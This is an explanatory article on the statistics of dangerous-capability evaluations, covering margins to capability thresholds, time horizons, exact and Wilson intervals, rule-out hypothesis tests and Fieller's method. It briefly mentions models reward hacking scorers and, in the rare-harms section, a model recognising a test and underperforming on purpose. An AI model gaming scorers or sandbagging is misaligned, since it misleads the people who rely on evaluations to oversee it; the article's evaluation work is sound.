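# Statistical uncertainty in capability margins estimated from small sets of test tasks

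## Capability thresholds, margins and the data behind them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something that would cause serious harm if people misused the model or lost control of it. Evaluators give the model tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, such as breaking into computer systems or carrying out AI research unsupervised, and record how often it succeeds. Several large AI developers have published frameworks that name a capability threshold for each kind of danger, which is the level at which the company has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer whose model scores below the threshold can argue that its existing safeguards are enough. The strength of that argument depends on the capability margin, which is the distance between the measured capability and the threshold, and on how precisely evaluators can estimate that margin from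 a small set of test tasks.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is close enough to one of its capability thresholds for precision to matter. The threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and in August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its best guess was that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic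 using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported. Both ranges include the threshold of 2. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed-up that AI itself causes, and METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up it saw to AI. Even so, the margin is not comfortable. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

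A developer that wants to avoid this position has to act while a model is still some way below the threshold. The safety buffer is the smallest margin the developer requires before it treats a model as below the threshold. Part of the buffer allows for capability gains after a test, since training continues between rounds of tests, and after release users find prompts and tools that get more out of the same model. Another part covers ability that the test failed to draw out. The rest covers measurement noise, since a different set of equally suitable tasks, or another attempt at the same ones, would have given a different score.

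### One margin on three scales

The simplest scale for a margin is percentage points of success. If a developer sets the threshold at 50% success on its task suite (the fixed set of test tasks) and the model succeeds in 35% of its attempts, the margin is 15 points. Points stay close to the raw data, but they are meaningful only for that suite. If the developer replaced a third of the tasks with easier ones, the margin would shrink even though the model had not changed.

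Time horizons get round part of this problem by borrowing a unit from outside the suite. Evaluators time skilled people on each task and use the human completion time as the measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the human completion time of tasks at which the model's fitted success rate equals 50%. If the threshold corresponds to a horizon of T*, the margin in doublings is

M = log₂(T*/h)

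For example, if the threshold is 40 hours, about a working week, and the measured horizon is 5 hours, the ratio is 8 and M = 3, so the horizon would have to double three times to reach the threshold. M is zero for a model exactly at the threshold and negative for a model beyond it. The logarithm suits the data because errors in a horizon are multiplicative. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR, put the historical error bars at a factor of about two in each direction. That is an error of about 1 in M either way, whether the horizon is ten minutes or ten hours.

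Multiplying M by the doubling time converts the margin into months. METR estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, three doublings take 393 days, or about 13 months. A fit to models released since 2024 gives a doubling time of 89 days, so three doublings take less than 9 months. A margin in months is easy to grasp, but it includes the error in the doubling time as well as the error in M.

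### Tasks, families, runs and a curve

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using about 170 tasks. The next suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228. METR has published its data, so outsiders can check and refit the results, and few other suites show more clearly how a horizon is estimated.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. Each task consists of written instructions, a place to submit an answer, and a program that scores the answer as success or failure. METR sorts the 228 tasks into 79 task families, which are groups of similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so the 228 tasks provide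 much less evidence than 228 independent tasks would.

The human times come from contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. About four of them typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to one very slow person). Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not obtain usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

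Staff then try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Next, they launch six runs, or attempts, at each task in a larger test set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this routine, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task in an earlier setup. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

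What remains is a long table of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a success curve to it, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success p for a task that takes a person time t:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the model's general ability, and β reflects how fast its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ h = α/β. The horizon is therefore calculated from two fitted numbers rather than observed directly. Every run in the table, including runs on tasks that take a person two minutes, has some influence on those numbers.

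A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore depends on the population of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian make this explicit by treating the suite as a random draw from a wider distribution of tasks and defining the true success curve as the average over that distribution. METR did not choose its actual tasks at random, however. It says that it updated the pool without a rigid selection rule, and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

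The suite has few long tasks, and a threshold is likely to lie in that range. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more. METR measured the human time for only 5 of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, which is less than the illustrative threshold of 40 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that an evaluator needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails in order to bracket its ability. When a model solves nearly everything, which is known as saturation, few tasks are left to bound its capability from above. Adding long tasks helps. When the previous version of the suite had 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. With 31 such tasks, it fell to 2.3 times.

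That was not enough for the models of 2026. Since May, METR has marked any measurement above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR released an update in November with far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure, even with the new tasks.

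### Where a margin can go wrong

Sampling noise is the error that comes from using one particular set of tasks and runs instead of others like them. It can make a margin look too large or too small, and it shrinks as the suite grows. An evaluator can estimate its size from the test data alone, which isn't possible for two other errors.

One source of error is a failure to elicit the model's full ability. A poor scaffold, a tight limit on run length or a broken tool can keep a model's score below what it is capable of, while little besides luck or cheating will push the score above that level. Weak elicitation therefore tends to make the margin look larger than it is. When METR moved its tests from one software framework, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, it compared the two on the same tasks. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and that of its o3 from 94 to 78, drops of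 0.6 and 0.3 doublings. Both models' scores fell by more than chance would readily explain, although Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. Had METR only ever used Inspect, it would have had no sign that GPT-4o could do better, and a hundred more runs per task would only have narrowed the interval around the lower number.

The tasks may also not represent the real danger. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work: a program scores every answer, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses these differences to argue against the whole measure. Data from inside AI companies suggest that the differences matter a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that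 would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. By then the best models had exceeded what a test suite with tasks many times longer could measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons at 80% success and finds that the benchmark figure is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of more than five doublings. His benchmark figure is extrapolated from a different index, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but even a ratio of four would be two doublings, twice METR's usual error bar.

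In these cases the test overstates the model's ability, and the margin on real work would be wider than the measured one. Relying on that would be rash, because an attacker who can easily retry and see at once whether an attack worked has a job rather like a benchmark task.

There is also the matter of T*. Companies tend to state thresholds in words, and somebody has to decide which time horizon corresponds to, say, a doubled pace of research. The author writing for METR calls that conversion nontrivial, since it requires data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking what it produced. T* is thus an estimate just as h is, and its error goes into the margin too. If the two errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale:

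var(M) = var(log₂ T*) + var(log₂ h)

Suppose h and the threshold T* are each uncertain by one doubling in either direction, and their errors are independent. The margin is then uncertain by √2, or about 1.4, doublings, so an estimated margin of 3 doublings ranges from 1.6 to 4.4. An evaluator who treats the threshold as exact would report a range of 2 to 4.

The assumption of independence may fail, depending on who supplied the human times. If slow contractors supplied the times behind both T* and h, both are too long by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. If T* is in hours of a company's own experts and h is in hours of contractors new to the problem, only h is too long, and the ratio is off by that factor. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the contractors have so little context.

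### Reading a confidence interval

METR calculates an interval for each horizon using a hierarchical bootstrap. In each round, a program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It refits the curve to this sample and records the horizon. The interval spans the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many rounds.

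The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, with fresh tasks from the same source and fresh runs each time, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true horizon, assuming the method works as intended. Concluding that the true horizon has a 95% chance of lying in one particular interval, as people often do, also requires a judgement about which horizons were plausible before the test, and the bootstrap doesn't include one. The "true horizon" here is only the horizon for this kind of task with this scaffold. The 95% doesn't account for poor elicitation or unrepresentative tasks.

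Point estimates deserve less attention than they get. On the earlier suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author writing for METR said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than comparisons between a model and a fixed threshold, because both models attempt the same tasks and an unusual selection of tasks affects them alike.

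The table below compares some published horizons with the illustrative 40-hour threshold, which is treated as exact. The first three rows use METR's figures for Time Horizon 1.1. The last row uses figures from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Margin to 40 hours, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) | 4.3 (3.6 to 5.0) |
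| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) | 3.5 (2.3 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | 2.9 (1.7 to 3.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 2.9) |

The first three rows predate a correction to the curve fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling (METR, 2026). This change is small compared with the intervals, which widen from 1.4 doublings for o3 to 3.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. The low end of the margin matters most for a release decision because it corresponds to the highest capability in the interval. For Opus 4.6, the low end is below zero. The central estimate is still almost two doublings short of the 40-hour threshold, and the interval is not evidence that the model has reached it. But a developer could not use this test to make a rule-out claim, which states that a model's capability is below the threshold.

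## What a success rate on a few dozen tasks can show

A margin in percentage points is the simplest kind because it needs no fitted curve. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50% and its model solves 10 of 40 tasks, attempting each task once. The measured success rate is 25%, so the margin is 25 points.

### Ten successes in forty tasks

To work out how much the count would vary from one set of 40 tasks to another, statisticians treat each run as the toss of a weighted coin, with the same unknown probability of success p every time and no influence of one toss on another. The binomial formula then gives the chance of exactly k successes in n runs:

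P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. The tasks don't have to be equally hard. If the evaluator draws them at random from a large pool and tries each one once, every run has the same chance of success before the draw, and p is the model's average success rate over the pool.

The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every value of p that is reasonably compatible with the count. Statisticians also call it the exact interval because it uses the binomial formula without approximation. For 10 successes in 40 tasks, the interval runs from 12.7% to 41.2%. If p were 12.7%, a model would score 10 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if p were 41.2%, it would score 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Subtracting these two values from 50% gives a margin of between about 9 and 37 points.

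Forty tasks are therefore enough to conclude that this model's success rate is below 50%, but not to determine precisely how far below. If the developer required a safety buffer of 10 points, the measured margin of 25 points would exceed it, but the interval would still include margins smaller than 10 points. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 tasks, because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

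### When the model never succeeds

It is tempting to read a score of zero as proof that a capability is absent. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 12 tasks in a test, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 22%. A model with that success rate would have a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 12. If it fails all 40 tasks in a larger test, the bound is about 7%.

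The same formula gives the number of tasks an evaluator needs. Ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this shortcut to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Even a low success rate matters when it is easy to try again after a failure. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts with a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success. A few dozen tasks can distinguish a 25% success rate from a 50% threshold, but they cannot show that repeated attempts with the model would all fail.

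### Why the usual error bars fail

Most error bars on AI benchmarks come from the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate p̂:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With 10 successes in 40 tasks, it works tolerably well and gives an interval of 12% to 38%. With 0 successes in 12 tasks, it fails because the expression under the square root is zero. The interval then has no width, as if the evaluator were certain that the model can never succeed.

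The interval can be unreliable even when a score of zero is not certain. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of scoring zero on a suite of 20 tasks, and the interval misses the true rate whenever that happens. Nominal 95% confidence intervals therefore contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated evaluations to measure how often several kinds of confidence interval contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Simple bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. They are calculated by resampling the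 observed results, so a set with no successes can only produce resamples with no successes.

The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is an average over true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The approximation does worst near zero, and evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities often care most about rates there.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the measured rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when the measured rate is zero. The Bayesian alternative first treats all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After k successes in n runs, the updated belief about p follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The table compares the methods on the two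 examples, using two-sided 95% intervals.

| Method | 10 successes in 40 | 0 successes in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 12% to 38% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 13% to 41% | 0% to 26% |
| Wilson | 14% to 40% | 0% to 24% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 14% to 40% | 0% to 25% |

The exact upper limit for 0 successes in 12 tasks is 26% here, up from 22% earlier, because the two-sided interval used here allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the earlier one-sided bound allows 5% at one end. A developer that wants to show only that a rate is low can reasonably use the one-sided bound if it says so.

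Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to the exact one, which they consider too wide. That is good advice for comparing models on a leaderboard. For a rule-out claim, the exact method has the advantage of at least 95% coverage at every true rate, while the others reach 95% only on average. Its extra width reduces the margin by a few points. The Bayesian interval also depends on its starting assumption. When the simulated models' true rates clustered in a narrow range instead of spreading evenly, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small samples, though the problem soon faded as the samples grew.

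### Testing a rule-out claim

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a rule-out claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the true success rate p is at or above the threshold p₀, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the capability is absent. They reject that assumption only if a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on as few tasks as the tested model did.

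With 40 tasks and a threshold of 50%, a model passes if it succeeds on 14 tasks or fewer. The power of the test is the chance that a model whose true success rate is below the threshold will pass. That chance is about 95% for a model with a true rate of 25%, 57% at 35%, and only 32% at 40%, even though a model at 40% is still 10 points below the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, similarly holds that confidence in arguments that a model is incapable of causing harm should fall as test results approach the threshold.

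Low thresholds are harder to rule out. An evaluator who wants to rule out a 5% success rate can plan for 59 runs and allow no successes, but a model with a true rate of 1% will fail that test nearly half the time, because a single success is enough to fail it. Allowing one or two successes makes such failures less likely but requires more runs.

| Successes allowed | Runs needed to rule out 5% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
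|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A test with only 12 runs has no power to rule out a 5% success rate, since a model with that rate scores zero 54% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Those evaluations were too small to give much assurance that the models lacked the capabilities, though the models may still have lacked them.

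The table assumes that the evaluator chooses one row in advance. An evaluator could easily violate this assumption, perhaps without meaning to, by checking the results after 59, 93 and 124 runs and stopping at the first pass. A model exactly at the 5% threshold would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

A sequential probability ratio test allows an evaluator to check after every run without this penalty. The evaluator compares two hypotheses, such as a true rate of 1% and a true rate of 5%, and keeps a running ratio of how well each predicts the results so far. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, in favour of 1%. Each success divides it by 5, which takes 39 more failures to offset. For error rates of 5% and 20%, the evaluator usually rules out 5% when the ratio reaches 16 and stops without ruling it out when the ratio falls to 0.21. Sixty-eight failures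 in a row rule out 5%, while two successes in the first 42 runs end the test without doing so. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that when the capability is truly absent, such a test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees, though an unlucky test can still take longer.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a different sequential method, developed at AISI, that stops testing when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. In nine trial settings with about 200 questions and 10 runs of each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Much less could be saved on a dangerous-capability suite with 40 tasks and one run of each. The target in those trials was an interval 5 points wide, whereas the exact interval for 10 successes in 40 is 28 points wide. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that stopping early is most dangerous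 when successes are rare, because a single success can be exactly what the test is meant to detect. The software therefore requires an interval one-fifth as wide when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It also needs the tasks in random order, because an early stop would overstate the model's ability if the easy tasks came first and make the margin look too large if the hard ones did.

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for five unrelated capabilities and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level. The chance of wrongly ruling out at least one is 23%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each capability is tested at the 1% level. Ruling out a 5% success rate then takes 90 failures in a row instead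 of 59. Simes's is less strict and ranks the five p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. On its own, though, it shows only that at least one of the five capabilities is below its threshold, which is rarely what a developer wants to know.

A developer that makes the single claim that all five capabilities are below their thresholds does not need to correct for multiple tests. It has to pass every test, and if any one capability is at or above its threshold, the chance of passing that test is at most 5%. However, requiring all five passes reduces power. With 124 runs per capability, a model whose true success rate is 1% on all five would pass all five tests only about half the time.

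### How large a benchmark rare harms require

For some harms, even a 1% success rate would be far too high. Kaur calculates how large a benchmark would have to be to provide evidence about much lower rates. The analysis concerns red-team benchmarks, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful output, but the same arithmetic applies to a task suite.

A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful output on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, the chance is 73%. Reducing the chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or 29,956 if the harm rate is 0.01%. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed for a harm rate of 1%, so a clean result on a typical benchmark is some evidence about common harms. This comparison considers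 only the suites' sizes, since one of them measures unnecessary refusals and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Suppose the choice is between a worrying harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as large. After n prompts with no harm, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so the odds fall by a factor of nearly 14. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and they fall by less than a quarter. Since Λ is close to e^(−np/2) when p is small, reducing the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value takes roughly

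n ≈ 2 ln(1/τ) / p

prompts. Read the other way, this sets a floor on the harm rates that a benchmark of a given size can address. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

If the worrying rate is as low as 0.01%, one harmful output in 520 prompts provides about 26 times as much evidence, measured in bits, as no harmful outputs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the related point that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's capability but leaves it uncertain how much higher the true level is.

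Better tests can avoid the floor. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would draw out a harmful capability 90% of the time if the model had it and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it did not. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The percentages are illustrative, and the 90% is hard to establish in practice because it requires a trial on a model known to have the capability. A model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose would also make the campaign less informative than it looked.

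### What counts as an independent trial

All of these numbers depend on independent trials, which are easy to overcount. If an evaluator runs a model 5 times on each of 12 tasks and the model fails every time, counting the runs as 60 independent trials gives an upper bound of 4.9%, which appears to rule out a 5% success rate. But if a model that fails a task once will always fail it, the 48 repeat runs add no information, and the upper bound is 22%, the same as for one run per task. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 11% under the beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that strong correlation is realistic, because GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon.

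Different tasks can also be near-copies of one another. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Kaur applies the formula to prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 prompts gives about as much information as 153 independent ones. This adjustment is rough, and Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model for calculating the interval.

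Bowyer and colleagues ran a separate simulation with grouped questions, such as several questions about the same passage of text. The normal approximation failed on small samples even with a standard correction for grouping. The exact and Wilson intervals also failed, because both assume independence. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. An exact interval is exact only for the binomial model, so an evaluator with 60 runs on 12 tasks cannot correct for grouping by choosing a better formula for 60 independent trials.

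Published results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, in which 4 of 328 prompts were flagged. That gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience. Trials can also be hard to count in expert attacks. A tester who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed.

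*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) shows why a result of zero needs careful interpretation. The study re-ran coding agents' solutions under an offline policy to see whether any would lose its original verdict, and none of the 281 solutions that could be evaluated did. If those results were independent, the upper bound on the loss rate would be about 1.1%. But the solutions came from only 110 tasks, and by the study's calculation, even 91 independent tasks with no losses would leave an upper bound of 3.24%, above the 3% level being tested. Another 31 solutions could not be evaluated. Of these, 11 were on eligible tasks but did not reproduce their original result, and counting them as losses raises the estimated rate, after weighting, from zero to 3.90%. Runs that crash or time out in a dangerous-capability test pose the same problem, because dropping them assumes that they would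 have succeeded no more often than the runs that finished.

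## The interval around the point where success falls to 50 percent

A margin in doublings depends on the time horizon, which is one fitted number divided by another. Evaluators estimate both numbers, with error, from the same tasks. Dividing by an uncertain number makes the error uneven, so the true horizon may be somewhat shorter than the estimate or much longer, and a longer horizon would weaken a safety argument.

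Toxicologists faced this problem decades before AI evaluators did. They give groups of animals different doses of a substance, fit an S-shaped curve to the share that respond, and estimate the dose at which half respond. The arithmetic is the same when task length replaces dose and failure replaces response.

### The crossing point as a ratio

Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a task's human completion time in hours, so that x is 0 for a one-hour task, 1 for a two-hour task and 3 for an eight-hour task. The fitted success curve is then

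logit p = a − b·x

where logit p is another name for the log odds of success, and a and b are the fitted estimates of α and β. With x measured this way, the intercept a is the model's log odds on a one-hour task, and b is the slope. The crossing point is the difficulty at which the curve reaches a set level, in this case 50%. The log odds are zero there, so a − b·x50 = 0 and

x50 = a/b

Suppose a fit gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.6. The model then succeeds on about 82% of one-hour tasks, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 with each doubling of task length. Success falls to 50% at x = 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, which corresponds to a task length of 2^2.5, or about 5.7 hours. If the capability threshold is 40 hours (x = 5.32), the margin is 2.8 doublings.

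Suppose the standard errors are 0.5 for a and 0.2 for b, with no covariance. If a is exactly right, a true slope one standard error steeper, at 0.8, lowers the horizon by 0.6 doublings to 3.7 hours, while a slope one standard error shallower, at 0.4, raises it by 1.25 doublings to 13.5 hours. At 1.96 standard errors, the two horizons are 2.9 hours and 148 hours. With a slope of zero there would be no horizon, because the model would do equally well on tasks of every length.

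### The delta method

The usual shortcut for the error of a calculated quantity is the delta method, which treats a/b as a straight line near the estimate. A small change in a moves the crossing by 1/b times that change, and a small change in b moves it by −x50/b times that change. Combining the two gives

var(x50) ≈ [var(a) − 2·x50·cov(a, b) + x50²·var(b)] / b²

In the example, the variance is (0.25 + 6.25 × 0.04)/0.36, or 1.39, and the standard error is 1.18 doublings. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for x50 of 0.19 to 4.81, or 1.1 to 28 hours, which is below the 40-hour threshold. A developer using this method would report a margin of at least half a doubling and could make a rule-out claim.

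The interval is symmetric in doublings, but the calculation with steeper and shallower slopes shows that the error is asymmetric. The straight line is a good approximation when the slope's standard error is a small fraction of the slope, and a third is too large.

### Fieller's method

E. C. Fieller, a statistician whose fullest account of the method appeared in 1954, avoided the division. Take any candidate for the true crossing point and call it x. If the candidate is right, the true log odds at x are zero, and the fitted log odds a − b·x differ from zero only because of the errors in a and b. The evaluator keeps the candidate if the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The interval consists of every candidate that passes:

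(a − b·x)² ≤ 1.96² · [var(a) − 2x·cov(a, b) + x²·var(b)]

With the numbers in the example, this becomes 0.206x² − 1.8x + 1.29 ≤ 0. The solutions run from 0.79 to 7.94, which corresponds to 1.7 to 245 hours. The 40-hour threshold is well inside this range, so the margin could be anything from 4.5 doublings below the threshold to 2.6 doublings above it.

The two methods disagree because they calculate the standard error at different points. The standard error of a − b·x is 0.71 at the estimated crossing and 1.18 at 40 hours, because an error in the slope has more effect further along the curve. The delta method uses 0.71 everywhere, while the other method recalculates the standard error at each point it tests. At 40 hours the fitted log odds are −1.69, which is 2.4 standard errors below zero using 0.71 but only 1.4 using 1.18. The Wilson interval improves on the normal approximation in the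 same way, by recalculating the standard error at each value it tests.

The next table keeps a, b and the standard error of a as they were and changes only the standard error of the slope.

| Standard error of the slope | Delta method, hours | Fieller's method, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 to 20 | 1.8 to 27 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 to 23 | 1.8 to 54 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 to 28 | 1.7 to 245 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 to 35 | 1.7 to about 20,000 |
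| 0.31 | 0.7 to 46 | 1.6 to no upper limit |

As the standard error of the slope grows, Fieller's lower limit barely changes, while the upper limit increases rapidly. There is no upper limit once the standard error passes 0.6/1.96, or about 0.31, because the 95% interval for the slope then includes zero and the data are compatible with a success rate that never falls as tasks get harder. The algebra also admits some very short horizons, but these belong to curves that rise with difficulty and can be ignored. An interval with no upper limit accurately describes a test that bounded the model's ability from below but not from above. No method that always returns a finite interval can keep its 95% coverage when the true slope may be close to zero.

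A developer with a fixed threshold, here 40 hours, can avoid the ratio by estimating how often the model would succeed on tasks of that length. In the example the fitted rate is 16%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 65%. The interval includes 50%, so the evaluator reaches the same conclusion as with Fieller's method, in units that are easier to explain. A one-sided test, which needs only 1.645 standard errors, also fails to show that the horizon is below 40 hours, because the one-sided upper bound is 70 hours.

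Fieller's method assumes that a and b follow bell curves with known standard errors, which is only roughly true when they are estimated from a few dozen successes and failures. It also uses the standard errors from the fit, which are too small if the fitting software treats repeated runs and related tasks as independent.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

The bootstrap that METR uses deals with related tasks directly. Applied to a suite of 79 families with six runs per task, it works as follows:

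1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79, with repeats allowed. Some families will appear two or three times, and about a third will not appear.
2. Within each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with repeats.
3. Within each task drawn, draw six of its six runs, with repeats.
4. Fit the curve to the resulting table and record a/b.
5. Repeat thousands of times, sort the recorded crossings, and read off the values that cut away the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

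The method works without a formula for the covariance, and the interval can be as lopsided as the recorded crossings. But the method takes a lot of computing. METR estimates in its notes on the measure that the full analysis requires about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the intervals. This is one reason METR has kept to a simple curve.

For the worked example, an evaluator can imitate the bootstrap by drawing a and b from bell curves with the stated standard errors. The resulting interval is close to Fieller's, with a lower limit of 1.7 hours and an upper limit that depends on how the evaluator treats draws with a negative slope. Roughly one draw in 740 has a negative slope and therefore no sensible crossing. Dropping those draws gives an upper limit of 220 hours, and counting them as infinite horizons gives 245.

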